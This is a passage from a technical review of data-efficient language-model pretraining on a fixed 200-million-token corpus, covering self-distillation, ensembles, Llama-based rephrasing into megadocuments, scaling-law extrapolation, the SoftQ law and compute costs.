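$$\min_k\big(-\ln P_k(x)\big) \;\le\; -\ln\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}P_k(x)\right) \;\le\; \min_k\big(-\ln P_k(x)\big)+\ln 8$$

On a document of 1,000 tokens, ln 8 comes to only 0.002 nats per token, so the perfect copy would do almost exactly as well as the best member for that document. The members have an average loss of about 3.71, and models that differ only in their seeds probably have similar losses over a whole document. The perfect copy would therefore have a loss well above 3.36.

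A perfect copy would in effect identify which member generated a passage and then match that member's predictions. A 300M student has too few parameters to store eight models of its own size, so it probably blends their predictions instead, which is closer to what an ensemble does. The real text in the mixture also helps, but nobody has measured how much the blending and the real text each contribute.

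Distilling an ensemble this way has some theoretical support. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves, for models that write out their reasoning, that a single model trained on a majority-vote ensemble's output can keep the ensemble's error rate. But the proof requires fresh prompts for the ensemble to answer. A fixed corpus provides none, so the ensemble has to generate all of its text without a prompt.

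### A student that beats its teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same size and architecture. Kim and colleagues used one member of the ensemble, with a loss of 3.71, as the teacher. The table compares the students with models trained only on the corpus, all with 300 million parameters.

| Model | Training text | Tokens processed | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 32 passes over the corpus | 6.7B | 3.71 |
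| Best ordinary model | 16 passes over the corpus | 3.3B | 3.57 |
| Self-distilled, no real text | Generated text only | 6.7B | 4.07 |
| Self-distilled, 1:1 | 16 passes, plus as much generated text | 6.7B | 3.44 |
| Self-distilled, 1:3 | 16 passes, plus three times as much generated text | 13.4B | 3.43 |
| Distilled from eight models, 1:9 | 16 passes, plus nine times as much generated text | 33.4B | 3.36 |

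The drop in loss from the teacher's 3.71 to the student's 3.44 exaggerates the benefit, because the teacher was trained to be a good ensemble member and is overfitted when used alone. The fair comparison is with the best ordinary model, at 3.57, and gives a gain of 0.13 or 0.14 nats. This is still large enough for a 300M model to match the lowest loss predicted for a single regularised model of any size.

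A better teacher did not lower the student's loss, which was 3.44 when Kim and colleagues used the best ordinary model as the teacher and 3.43 when they used the overfitted one.

The cleanest comparison here is between the 1:1 student and the student without real text, since both processed the same number of tokens at the same learning rate and batch size. With unlimited generated text, a perfect student would match its teacher's 3.71. The student without real text reached only 4.07, even after a search for the best weight decay. It had 6.7 billion tokens to learn from, about 22 per parameter, and its teacher had generated all of them, so they differed from the real web text in the validation set.

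### Why no information has to appear from nowhere

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule out such an improvement. Let W be the true patterns of web text, C the corpus, and G the text that a model trained on C generates. Since G depends on W only through C,

$$I(W;G) \le I(W;C)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Generated text therefore cannot contain more information about real text than the corpus does. Training a student on both also provides no extra information about real text, because I(W; C, G) = I(W; C).

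The theorem limits what even an ideal learner could extract from the corpus, but ordinary training extracts much less. Raising weight decay lowered the loss on this corpus from 3.75 to below 3.5 without adding any information, and averaging several models lowered it further. Generated text can also help a student use more of what the corpus already contains. Nothing suggests that a loss of 3.43 is near the limit for an ideal learner.

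The theorem also doesn't imply that a student must do worse than its teacher. An overfitted teacher uses some of the information in its parameters badly, for example by being too confident, so a student with less information can still make better predictions.

### What the generated text might be doing

Kim and colleagues favour Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that self-distillation is implicit ensembling. The student starts from its own random parameters, so it learns some features of the real text that its teacher missed. It also learns the teacher's features from the teacher's output, and ends up with roughly the combined features of two models.

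The size of the gain is consistent with implicit ensembling, since the self-distilled student does slightly better than the estimated 3.46 to 3.49 for an ensemble of two 300M models. Implicit ensembling also explains why an overfitted teacher is as useful as a good one, since overfitted models make good ensemble members. It also explains why text from eight models produces a better student than text from one, even though the mixing ratio was tuned for each. But Allen-Zhu and Li's proof covers image classifiers that match a teacher's probabilities, and nobody has looked for the two sets of features in a language model.

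Generated text may also act as regularisation. The best weight decay for both kinds of student was the customary 0.1, one sixteenth of the best value for an ordinary 300M model. This may be because generated text spaces out the repeats of the real text. With nine generated batches for every real one, a passage recurs about every 8,000 steps, instead of every 800 when the model trains on the corpus alone. At a decay of 0.1 and the peak learning rate, the optimiser's memory is about 3,300 steps, so only 9% of the update from a passage remains when it recurs, compared with 79% for the corpus alone. That memory covers 0.4 passes over the real text, which is within the range for the tuned models with strong decay. With three generated batches for every real one, it covers about one pass, so the match is looser for self-distillation.

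Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, provide further evidence that the benefits of distillation and weight decay partly overlap. They trained a student with 135 million parameters for 16 epochs on 262 million tokens to match the probabilities of a published model with 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary training, distillation lowered the loss by 0.135 nats at a weight decay of 0.1, but by only 0.062 nats at a weight decay of 1.0. Stronger weight decay could therefore supply roughly half the apparent benefit. On fresh text, where there is little overfitting to prevent, distillation lowered the loss by only 0.017 nats.

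However, regularisation can't fully explain the result of Kim and colleagues' experiment, because they compared the student with a model whose weight decay was already tuned.

A third possibility is that the student benefits from more varied text. Generated passages differ every time, as masked ones do, but they read more like ordinary prose. Variety alone is not enough, since the student trained only on generated text had the most varied data and did worst, but it may help in combination with real text. Masking lowered the loss of strongly regularised models by at most 0.03 nats, so if variety explains the student's gain, plausible new sentences are a much better source of it than gaps in old ones.

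#### Self-distillation and ensembling do not add up

If self-distillation is an implicit form of ensembling, averaging several self-distilled models should bring little benefit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. As they added members, the loss approached 3.32 for ensembles of self-distilled models and 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models. Self-distilled models did better in small ensembles, but this advantage vanished as the ensembles grew.

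They take this as support for implicit ensembling. The result does show that self-distillation mainly removes errors that differ between models, which averaging would remove anyway. But strong weight decay with fewer epochs behaves similarly, since it improved single 300M models and made the limit of their ensemble worse. A method that only regularised the student could therefore fail this test too, and I expect the two explanations to remain hard to separate until someone measures what the student has learned.

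Whichever explanation is right, self-distillation makes a better small model but has not lowered the best loss that unlimited compute can reach on a fixed corpus.

### Model collapse

Kim and colleagues cite several studies warning that models get worse when trained on other models' output, a problem known as model collapse. The worry is usually about repeated generations, where each model is trained on the previous one's text.

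Sampling is one cause. Suppose that a phrase has probability f of appearing at any given position. The chance that it is absent from a sample of n tokens is about

$$e^{-fn}$$

A phrase that occurs once per billion tokens is missing from 37% of samples of a billion tokens. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase cannot learn it, so the text it generates to train the next model will rarely or never include it. Rare facts and unusual wording disappear first. Each model's mistakes also become part of the next model's training text.

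The student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, which shows how much damage even one round of training on generated text can do. Keeping the corpus in the mixture prevented this damage, even when real text made up only a tenth of the batches, because the student still saw every rare phrase in the original. The most optimistic earlier study, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, also suggested that self-generated text can sometimes help, but Kim and colleagues note that its comparisons did not hold data or compute equal.

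Kim and colleagues tested only one generation of distillation. The closest thing to a longer test is q0, where each snapshot learned from the previous one for dozens of cycles and the ensemble kept improving. But q0's models also trained on the real text throughout, and they matched the previous snapshot's probabilities on real passages, so they never trained on text generated by one another.

### Earlier and later work on small corpora

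Before 2025, researchers had found student models that beat their teachers, mostly through BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Its smallest track allows 10 million words.

For the first contest, Timiryasov and Tastet (2023, *Baby Llama*) trained two teachers on those 10 million words, with 360 million and 705 million parameters. They then trained a student with 58 million parameters for six epochs on the same words, giving equal weight to the next-token loss and to the teachers' averaged predictions. On most tests that needed no further training, the student outperformed both teachers, their averaged predictions, and an identical model trained without teachers. Using four or six teachers did not help.

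They had not tuned the settings systematically, so the teachers might have been poorly trained. To address this objection, Tastet and Timiryasov (2024), in *BabyLlama-2*, gave teachers and student the same architecture, with 345 million parameters, and trained 265 models in a search for better settings. Students with two teachers still had a lower loss than any model from the search, and students with three did slightly better. The gain was far smaller than the gain from training on ten times as much text.

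Their weight decay was 5, fifty times the usual value, a year before Kim and colleagues argued for strong decay in general. At their learning rate of 0.0007, this shrank the parameters by 0.35% per step, close to the 0.48% for the tuned 300M model. So in that experiment too, distillation helped on top of strong regularisation.

Distillation improves scores on language tests less consistently than it improves loss. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) repeated the 2023 recipe on two corpora, a BabyLM collection and the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and trained each student with and without teachers. Distillation added 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Another test measures how well a model keeps track of objects as they move between boxes. With 10 million words of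 training text, distillation raised the *Britannica* student's score on this test by 11 points and lowered the BabyLM student's by 8. With 37 million words, both effects were under half a point. Scores on this test also vary a lot with the random seed, so the large swings may be partly chance. The students had a weight decay of only 0.1, so even the BLiMP gain might differ for a well-regularised model.

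When text is plentiful, a teacher of the student's own size helps much less. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens without repetition, using a 1.7B teacher that had also been trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity on text from the same source fell by 1.0%, or about 0.01 nats. This may overstate the effect, because the teacher was trained on a partly different selection of text and could transfer some of that information to the student. Self-distillation on Kim and colleagues' small corpus gained more than ten times as much, as one would expect if self-distillation mainly reduces the harm from repetition.

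### Rewriting the corpus with another model

A model trained on 200 million tokens writes poor prose and can't follow instructions. To rewrite the corpus, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a published Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

They took 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and prompted Llama to rewrite each one as a Wikipedia-style article up to 32 times. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so 32 rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion tokens. They trained a 300M-parameter student on two streams of text, one with only the originals and one with the rewrites and another copy of the originals. They tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of passes over the originals and the share of each stream.

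The best 300M-parameter model trained on the originals alone had a loss of 3.55. With 32 rewritten versions per document, the loss fell to 3.41. The validation set contained only real web text, so training on Wikipedia-style rewrites improved the prediction of ordinary web pages. More versions would probably help little, because the loss had nearly levelled off.

To convert this into data efficiency, they used the 2025 curve for the standard recipe, with D in billions of tokens:

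$$L(D) = \frac{1.30}{D^{0.23}} + 1.89$$

On this curve, a loss of 3.55 corresponds to 345 million tokens and a loss of 3.41 to 507 million, a ratio of 1.47 (1.48 with unrounded losses). These figures are smaller than the 5.17 reported for the joint recipe because their baseline is the tuned 300M model rather than the standard recipe.

#### Joining and stretching documents

Ordinary rephrasing shuffles the rewritten versions, so the training data doesn't show the student which 32 came from the same page. Kim and colleagues got better results from the same Llama output by joining all versions of a document end to end, with the original last, into what they call a megadocument. With 32 versions, a megadocument runs to about 24,000 tokens, nearly six times the student's context length. Training on megadocuments raised data efficiency to 1.64.

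Putting the original last worked better than putting it first. The suspected reason is that recovering a detailed page from simpler summaries is harder than summarising it, and teaches the student more.

Another kind of megadocument inserts generated text into the original document at up to 32 points. At each point, Llama takes the text before and after it and generates the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one to the other. These "latent thoughts" average 424 tokens. Adding them gave a data efficiency of 1.80 with about 40% less generated text than rephrasing needed.

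Megadocuments let the student train for longer before it overfits. With 32 generations per document, the best number of passes over the originals rose from 16 to 32, and the best share for the synthetic stream rose from 75% to 90%, which together mean five times as many training steps. Megadocuments still did better than ordinary rephrasing when they used the settings that were best for rephrasing, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generations. The best settings for megadocuments were the highest values the search allowed, so higher values might improve the results further.

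As in self-distillation, training worked better with the real text included. With two joined versions per document, removing the stream of original documents raised the loss from 3.456 to 3.521, cancelling about 70% of the gain.

The two papers can be put on one scale by applying the same curve to the distillation results of 2025. In the table, the data efficiencies for distillation and the final losses for the two kinds of megadocument are calculated from that curve:

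| Method | Who wrote the extra text | Change in loss | Data efficiency over a tuned 300M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | One 300M model trained on the corpus | 3.57 to 3.43 | 1.46 |
| Ensemble distillation | Eight 300M models trained on the corpus | 3.57 to 3.36 | 1.79 |
| Rephrasing | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.55 to 3.41 | 1.48 |
| Joined versions | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.55 to 3.37 | 1.64 |
| Latent thoughts | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.55 to 3.34 | 1.80 |

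Eight small models trained only on the corpus were about as useful as the best method that used Llama. The comparison is rough because the 2026 experiments used a different sample of web pages and let the student attend across document boundaries. The published dimensions of the 300M model in those experiments also match those of the 150M model in the earlier paper, though the baseline loss suggests that this is a misprint.

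All three methods that use Llama also improve ensembles, unlike self-distillation. Each lowered the predicted loss of an ensemble of infinitely many 300M models by at least 0.12 nats, from 3.31, even though the settings for the megadocument ensembles had not been tuned.

### Is the corpus still fixed?

Strictly speaking, the corpus is no longer fixed when Llama 3.1 generates training text for the student. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 78,000 times the student's corpus. When it rewrites a page or explains a step in an argument, it can add facts and phrasing from text the student never saw. The generated text therefore doesn't depend on the corpus alone, and the data processing inequality doesn't limit it to the information in the corpus.

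Cai and colleagues' experiment shows how much an outside teacher can help. For the first half of training, they made distillation harder by mixing small random amounts of eight other tokens into each token's input vector. The student had to match the teacher's predictions for this noisy text. This lowered the loss by about another 0.02 nats. The student trained on 262 million unique tokens and reached a loss of about 3.147, slightly below the 3.154 that ordinary training reached on 4.2 billion fresh tokens, although that baseline had a weaker weight decay. Calling this a sixteenfold gain in data efficiency would be misleading, because the teacher had been trained on far more data than either model.

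Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They used an outside generator because training a capable one from scratch was too expensive, and they worry more about its knowledge entering through latent thoughts than through rephrasing. They give several reasons to expect the methods to work without an outside generator.

Their main experiment repeats the comparison with a student of 1.5 billion parameters. The gain was larger than with the smaller student for all three methods, by at least 0.06 nats, even with a less thorough search for settings. If the student gained only because Llama was so much stronger, a stronger student should have gained less. The result is useful evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a 1.5B model trained on 200 million tokens is still very weak compared with Llama, so the gap hardly narrowed. A larger student also overfits more easily,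 which gives it more to gain from extra text, and it has more room to store whatever Llama adds.

In a 2025 experiment by Kotha and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was both generator and student. It rewrote a collection of articles with 1.3 million tokens into 840 million tokens and then trained on the result. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training repeatedly on the originals. Because Llama had already been trained, the experiment shows that a capable model can learn from its own rewrites of a small new corpus, but leaves open whether a model can become capable that way. A generator with 1 billion parameters did not produce useful text, and its output sometimes made the student worse.

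The same experiment suggests that rephrasing depends more on the generator's skill than on its knowledge, because a generator with 70 billion parameters was hardly better than one with 8 billion. If the benefit came mainly from facts stored in the generator, the larger one should have helped more. Kim and colleagues compare rephrasing to blurring or otherwise altering images, which helps vision models without adding information about the world.

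The ensemble results fit both readings. The 2026 paper presents the lower ensemble limit as a sign that the Llama methods work differently from self-distillation. But outside knowledge would also lower the limit, because it corrects mistakes that every model trained on the small corpus makes.

A direct test would train the generator and the student on the same corpus, which would have to be large enough to produce a model that can rewrite text well. A corpus of 200 million tokens is too small. A developer with trillions of tokens already has such a model and could use it to rewrite the text it was trained on. The corpus would then really be fixed, but nobody has yet run the controlled comparison.

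## Predicted limits and how far they can be trusted

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the joint recipe's limit of 3.17 on 200 million tokens. They also expect a similar advantage on much larger corpora. Both claims depend on extrapolating to unlimited models, and the second also depends on extrapolating to far more text.

### The argument for a lasting multiple

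The argument has four premises:

1. On a fixed corpus, the loss falls along a power law as the model or the ensemble grows.
2. The floor of the fitted curve is the loss that the recipe would really approach.
3. These limits themselves fall along a power law as the corpus grows.
4. The power laws for different recipes share the same exponent and the same floor.

Suppose that the baseline's loss on D tokens is A₁/D^α + E and the better recipe's is A₂/D^α + E, with A₂ smaller than A₁. The baseline needs D′ tokens to match the better recipe, where A₁/D′^α = A₂/D^α. The data efficiency is therefore

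$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

D has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the multiple is the same for every corpus.

Both versions of the paper print this ratio inverted, as (A₂/A₁)^(1/α) instead of (A₁/A₂)^(1/α). With A₁ = 1.30, A₂ = 0.89 and α = 0.23, the correct form gives about 5.2. The printed form gives 0.19, which would mean that the better recipe used text less efficiently. The error does not affect the published multiples, which Kim and colleagues calculated directly from the baseline's curve.

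### Curves fitted to the limits of other curves

To find out how the limits change with the amount of text, Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Each smaller corpus is part of the larger ones. The number of fitting stages depends on the recipe:

| Recipe | First fit | Second fit | Third fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Loss of the best model against corpus size (1 curve) | None | None |
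| Regularised | Loss against model size (4 curves) | Their limits against corpus size (1 curve) | None |
| Joint | Loss against number of members (16 curves) | Their limits against member size (4 curves) | Those limits against corpus size (1 curve) |

The standard recipe's loss stops falling at a finite model size, so there is no need to extrapolate a limit. Kim and colleagues instead used the 600M model's loss for all four corpora.

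The joint-recipe experiments used ensembles of up to five members at each of 16 combinations of corpus size and member size, which gives 80 ensemble losses. The 21 fitted curves have three constants each, or 63 in total, and an error in an early fit carries into every later one.

The evidence for the fourth premise is that the three final curves have similar exponents (between 0.23 and 0.24) and similar floors (between 1.89 and 1.96).

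There is also a theoretical reason to expect equal floors. If a recipe could learn the true probabilities of text from unlimited data and compute, its loss would equal the entropy of text, which is the same for every recipe. This argument does not constrain the exponents.

### Why the order of the two limits does not matter

The joint recipe takes both the member size N and the number of members K to infinity. Kim and colleagues take K to infinity first because they can then choose one group of settings for each member size that suits a very large ensemble. Taking N first would require new settings for every combination of N and K.

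Let f(N, K) be the lowest loss of K members of size N under the best settings. If f never rises when N or K grows, the order makes no difference:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\lim_{K\to\infty} f(N,K) \;=\; \inf_{N,K} f(N,K) \;=\; \lim_{K\to\infty}\lim_{N\to\infty} f(N,K)$$

The middle expression is the greatest lower bound on the loss over all ensembles. If the loss never rises with K, then for a fixed N it approaches its greatest lower bound for that N as K grows. As N grows, those bounds approach the greatest lower bound over all N and K. The same reasoning works with N and K exchanged.

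The guarantee does not hold in general without this condition. For example, if f(N, K) were N/(N + K), taking K to infinity first would give 0, while taking N first would give 1. Here larger members make the ensemble worse, as they can under the standard recipe. Kim and colleagues saw no violation of the condition in their experiments as long as they tuned regularisation.

The proof concerns the true limits. Two sequences of fitted curves could still give different answers, and Kim and colleagues fitted only one.

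### Turning a loss into an amount of text

Solving the standard recipe's fitted curve for D, in billions of tokens, gives the amount of text that the baseline needs to reach a loss L:

$$D' = \left(\frac{1.30}{L-1.89}\right)^{1/0.23}$$

For the regularised recipe's limit of 3.43, the fraction is 1.30/1.54 = 0.844 and D′ is 0.479 billion tokens, which is 2.29 times the actual corpus of 0.209 billion. For the joint recipe's limit of 3.17, the fraction is 1.016 and D′ is 1.07 billion tokens, which is 5.12 times the corpus. The published figure of 5.17 presumably comes from unrounded constants.

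The models that Kim and colleagues actually trained achieved most of these gains:

| Recipe | Data efficiency of the best trained model or ensemble | Data efficiency of the predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 2.09 (one 1.4B model) | 2.29 |
| Joint | 3.75 (five 1.4B models) | 5.17 |

The conversion itself is fairly safe at 200 million tokens, because all four matching amounts of text lie between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the range in which Kim and colleagues measured the baseline. It is less safe for the three larger corpora. Kim and colleagues report that the joint recipe's limit is worth about five times as much text or more at every corpus size they tested. Five times 400 million is already 2 billion, which is outside the measured range, so these comparisons extrapolate the baseline too.

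### How firm the limits are at 200 million tokens

The curve for the regularised recipe has three constants and is fitted to four points, so almost any smooth, flattening sequence of losses would give a good fit. The main fits have R² values of at least 0.998, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is probably due to the small number of points.

They therefore carried out two further checks on the single-model curve. In the first, they refitted it to models trained with other random seeds. The limit moved by at most 0.02 nats across three seeds. To see what this means in text, a small error ΔL in the loss changes the estimated amount of text by a fraction of about

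$$\frac{\Delta L}{\alpha\,(L-E)}$$

At a loss of 3.43, an error of 0.02 nats changes the multiple by about 6%, so 2.29 could be from 2.17 to 2.42. The same error in the joint limit would put its multiple between 4.8 and 5.5.

For the second check, they trained two larger models, with 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, and compared their losses with the curve's predictions. The errors were 0.005 and 0.008 nats, about the same as the difference between two runs of one model. This is better evidence than the R² values, because the curve was not fitted to the new models.

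The 1.4B model has few, wide layers, which might have raised its loss and therefore the predicted limit. The 1.5B model has 36 layers instead of 16, in proportion to the smaller models, and its loss was still close to the curve, which suggests that the 1.4B model's shape did not distort the prediction much. Large models with these better proportions still overfitted under the standard recipe, so shape does not explain the overfitting either.

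The test is less informative about the exponent. The curve predicts that the 3.2B model will be only 0.015 nats above the limit, so an error of 0.008 is about half the remaining distance. But the curve is nearly flat at that point, so a limit far from 3.43 would require the loss to start falling faster again.

The joint limit has had less testing. Ensemble curves fitted to four members closely match those fitted to eight, but Kim and colleagues note that their sensitivity checks do not cover the curves fitted to other curves. They advise treating the limits as rough estimates. But even an error of 0.05 nats would leave the joint multiple between 4.3 and 6.1, so a large advantage at 200 million tokens is well supported.

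### From billions of tokens to trillions

The four corpora span a factor of eight, whereas a prediction for 15 trillion tokens goes about 9,000 times beyond the largest of them.

Small differences in the fitted constants have large effects at that distance. The table compares three possible curves for the joint recipe. All three have a loss of 3.17 on 200 million tokens, and their constants lie within the published ranges. The baseline keeps its exponent of 0.23 and its floor of 1.89.

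| Exponent and floor of the joint recipe | Multiple at 200M tokens | At 1.6B | At 160B | At 15T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 and 1.89 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.24 and 1.89 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.24 and 1.93 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The first and third curves differ by less than 0.002 nats at all four corpus sizes that Kim and colleagues used. An experiment whose results vary by about 0.008 nats between seeds could not distinguish them at those sizes. At 15 trillion tokens, however, one curve predicts a multiple of 5.1 and the other predicts 1.8.

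Even if the curve were known exactly, the multiple would be hard to measure on a very large corpus. As the loss approaches its floor, L − E shrinks, so the same error in loss corresponds to more text. On the first curve, an error of 0.02 nats at 15 trillion tokens would change a multiple of 5.1 to 2.3 or 14, depending on its direction.

With perfect tuning, the better recipes cannot do worse than the baseline, because Kim and colleagues' search for the regularised recipe includes the customary weight decay of 0.1 and an ensemble can have a single member. The true multiple is therefore never below 1. For the same reason, a fitted floor higher than the baseline's cannot be right for unlimited text. At least one of the final curves has such a floor, so the fits are too imprecise to locate a floor to within a few hundredths of a nat.

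The results therefore support a multiple of roughly 4 to 7 for corpora up to perhaps a hundred times larger than those tested, if the power laws hold. At trillions of tokens, the fits are compatible with either almost no saving or a larger saving than at 200 million tokens.

### A law in which model size and text interact

The Chinchilla formula adds one term for model size to another for text. The difference in loss between two corpora is then the same for every model:

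$$L(N,U_1)-L(N,U_2) = \frac{B}{U_1^{\beta}}-\frac{B}{U_2^{\beta}}$$

Here U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of unique tokens. The expression no longer contains N, so extra text should help a tiny model exactly as much as a huge one. This is implausible when each model trains for as many epochs as it can use, because a tiny model soon runs out of capacity to learn from more text.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this with 20 strongly regularised models, in five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens. Larger models benefited more from additional text. According to the best-fitting curve, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 nats for the largest.

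Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because they fit separate constants for each corpus. But anyone who wants a single formula for both model size and text needs one in which the two interact. The paper proposes a law called SoftQ:

$$L = E + n^{-\alpha}, \qquad n^{-\rho} = B\left(U^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}\right)^{-\rho} + A\,N^{-\rho}$$

Here n is proportional to the number of skills the model learns. SoftQ comes from Eric Michaud's theory that a language model learns many separate skills, some needed far more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn. A corpus of U tokens then contains enough examples to learn roughly the U^(1/(1+α)) most common skills, while a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N. The rarer, unlearned skills add a loss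 proportional to n^−α.

The smaller of the two numbers mostly determines n. The constant ρ sets how abruptly the bottleneck shifts from model size to text, and with ρ = 1 the formula becomes the earlier "Quanta" law.

The table gives each law's typical error in nats (the root mean square):

| Law | Constants | All 20 models | Five models on 400M tokens, left out of the fit | Kim and colleagues' 16 models |
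|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ fits best in every comparison. The test on 400 million tokens is a real prediction, but 400 million is only a third more than the 300 million used for the fit.

#### What SoftQ implies for the floor

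For an unlimited model, SoftQ reduces to a power law in the amount of text, with exponent α/(1+α). In the theory, α describes how often each skill is needed in the text, so it should not depend on the training recipe. That would be a reason to expect different recipes to share an exponent, which they must do for a constant multiple to hold between them.

The fitted constants are too unstable to confirm this. The exponent is 0.12 for the paper's own models and 0.37 for Kim and colleagues'. The floor is 0.31 nats when fitted to all 20 of the paper's models, but practically zero when the five trained on 400 million tokens are left out. A floor of zero would mean that an ideal reader could predict every word with certainty. For Kim and colleagues' models, the floor is 2.44 nats. Differences in tokens and architecture may explain part of the variation between the two studies, but not the change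 from leaving out the five models.

The most informative comparison uses Kim and colleagues' own models. For a single model of unlimited size trained on 200 million tokens, SoftQ predicts a loss of about 3.46, close to their 3.43. For unlimited text, it predicts 2.44, whereas their curves level off between 1.89 and 1.96. Both fits describe the same 16 runs well, yet they differ by about half a nat on the loss with unlimited text. This undermines any argument that depends on that value, including the extrapolation to trillions of tokens.

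#### The 1.3-fold estimate for masking

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* also used SoftQ to express the gain from masked-input regularisation in text. For each corpus size, the paper fitted a separate curve to the masked models and took its limit. It then worked out how much text the unmasked recipe would need to reach that limit, using SoftQ's curve for an unlimited model:

$$L(U) = 0.306 + \frac{2.249}{U^{0.125}}$$

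With 200 million tokens, the masked recipe's predicted limit is 2.956. The unmasked recipe would need 268 million tokens to match it, or 1.34 times as many. This ratio is 1.28 at 300 million tokens and 1.29 at 400 million, but only 1.06 at 100 million.

The estimate depends on the law used for the unmasked models. At 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives 1.06 and the Quanta law gives 1.47. The estimate also depends heavily on extrapolating to unlimited model size. For the 1.4B model, the largest in the study, the fitted curves with and without masking differ by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats on 200 to 400 million tokens, which is equivalent to having about 1.1 times as much text. Most of the estimated saving therefore comes from comparing the limits of two different kinds of curve, and 1.1 is the safer figure for models of the sizes trained.

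### The price of saved text

The ensemble of five 1.4B models replaces 3.75 times as much text with a great deal of computation. A single 1.4B model did best with 8 epochs, and Kim and colleagues' rule of doubling the epochs for ensemble members gives 16. They do not list the members' epoch count separately, so the last row of the table relies on that rule. The compute figures use the usual approximation:

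| Training on 200M unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to the best standard run | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinchilla-sized model (10M), 1 epoch | 1.2 × 10^16 | 0.004 | Not measured |
| Best standard run (600M), 4 epochs | 2.9 × 10^18 | 1 | 1 |
| One regularised 1.4B model, 8 epochs | 1.3 × 10^19 | 4.7 | 2.09 |
| Five 1.4B models, 16 epochs each | 1.3 × 10^20 | 47 | 3.75 |

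The ensemble takes 47 times the compute of the best standard run and about 11,000 times that of a Chinchilla-sized model. If its members trained for only 8 epochs, both figures would halve.

The first doubling of data efficiency takes much less compute than the second. A single regularised model reaches a data-efficiency multiple of 2.09 with less than five times the compute of the standard run. Raising that to 3.75 takes another factor of ten in compute.

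A developer who could find 3.75 times as much text would do better to train the 600M model on it for 4 epochs, which would take about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, a twelfth of what the ensemble takes. The ensemble makes sense only when compute is abundant and more text is unavailable or very expensive.

These figures leave out the search for good settings. Kim and colleagues' logs list 333 runs for tuning weight decay and 338 for ensembles, though those runs cover several model and corpus sizes.

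The compute required also grows with the square of the corpus size, because keeping the same ratio of parameters to tokens means enlarging the models in proportion to the corpus. Training five such models on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10^29 FLOP, some 1,500 times the training compute of Grok 4. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that increase would take four to five years. A developer with less compute would have to use smaller models or fewer epochs, and the predicted limits would not apply.

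### Tests on larger corpora

Some experiments have tested parts of the recipe on more than 1.6 billion tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* found that weight decay above the usual 0.1 helped on 3 billion repeated tokens, but tested no value above 0.5. Kim and colleagues tried ensembles on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, but started from a model already trained on far more. Neither experiment measures how the limits for models trained from scratch change with corpus size.

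A direct test, training five models at the same ratio on 16 billion tokens, would take about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or only 0.2% of Grok 4's training compute. It would show whether an advantage of roughly this size survives a further tenfold increase in text. It could not settle what happens at 15 trillion tokens, because the curves that predict multiples of 5.1 and 1.8 there still differ by only 0.006 nats at 16 billion.

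## Benchmark tasks and further training of existing models

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text, but people use language models to answer questions and solve problems. In the fixed-corpus experiments, scores on simple tests improve with large reductions in loss but often not with small ones. These tests cover little of what a finished model has to do.

### Three easy tests

Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project, so they could not have favoured recipes that happened to suit the tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on 200 million tokens:

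| Model | ARC-Easy | PIQA | SciQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Best standard model (300M) | 42.0 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 55.3 |
| Best regularised model (1.4B) | 45.7 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 60.7 |
| Self-distilled 300M model | 46.7 | 62.4 | 72.6 | 60.5 |
| 300M model distilled from eight | 48.4 | 62.8 | 75.3 | 62.2 |
| Ensemble of five 300M models | 49.3 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 63.0 |
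| Ensemble of five 1.4B models | 49.7 | 66.4 | 77.1 | 64.4 |

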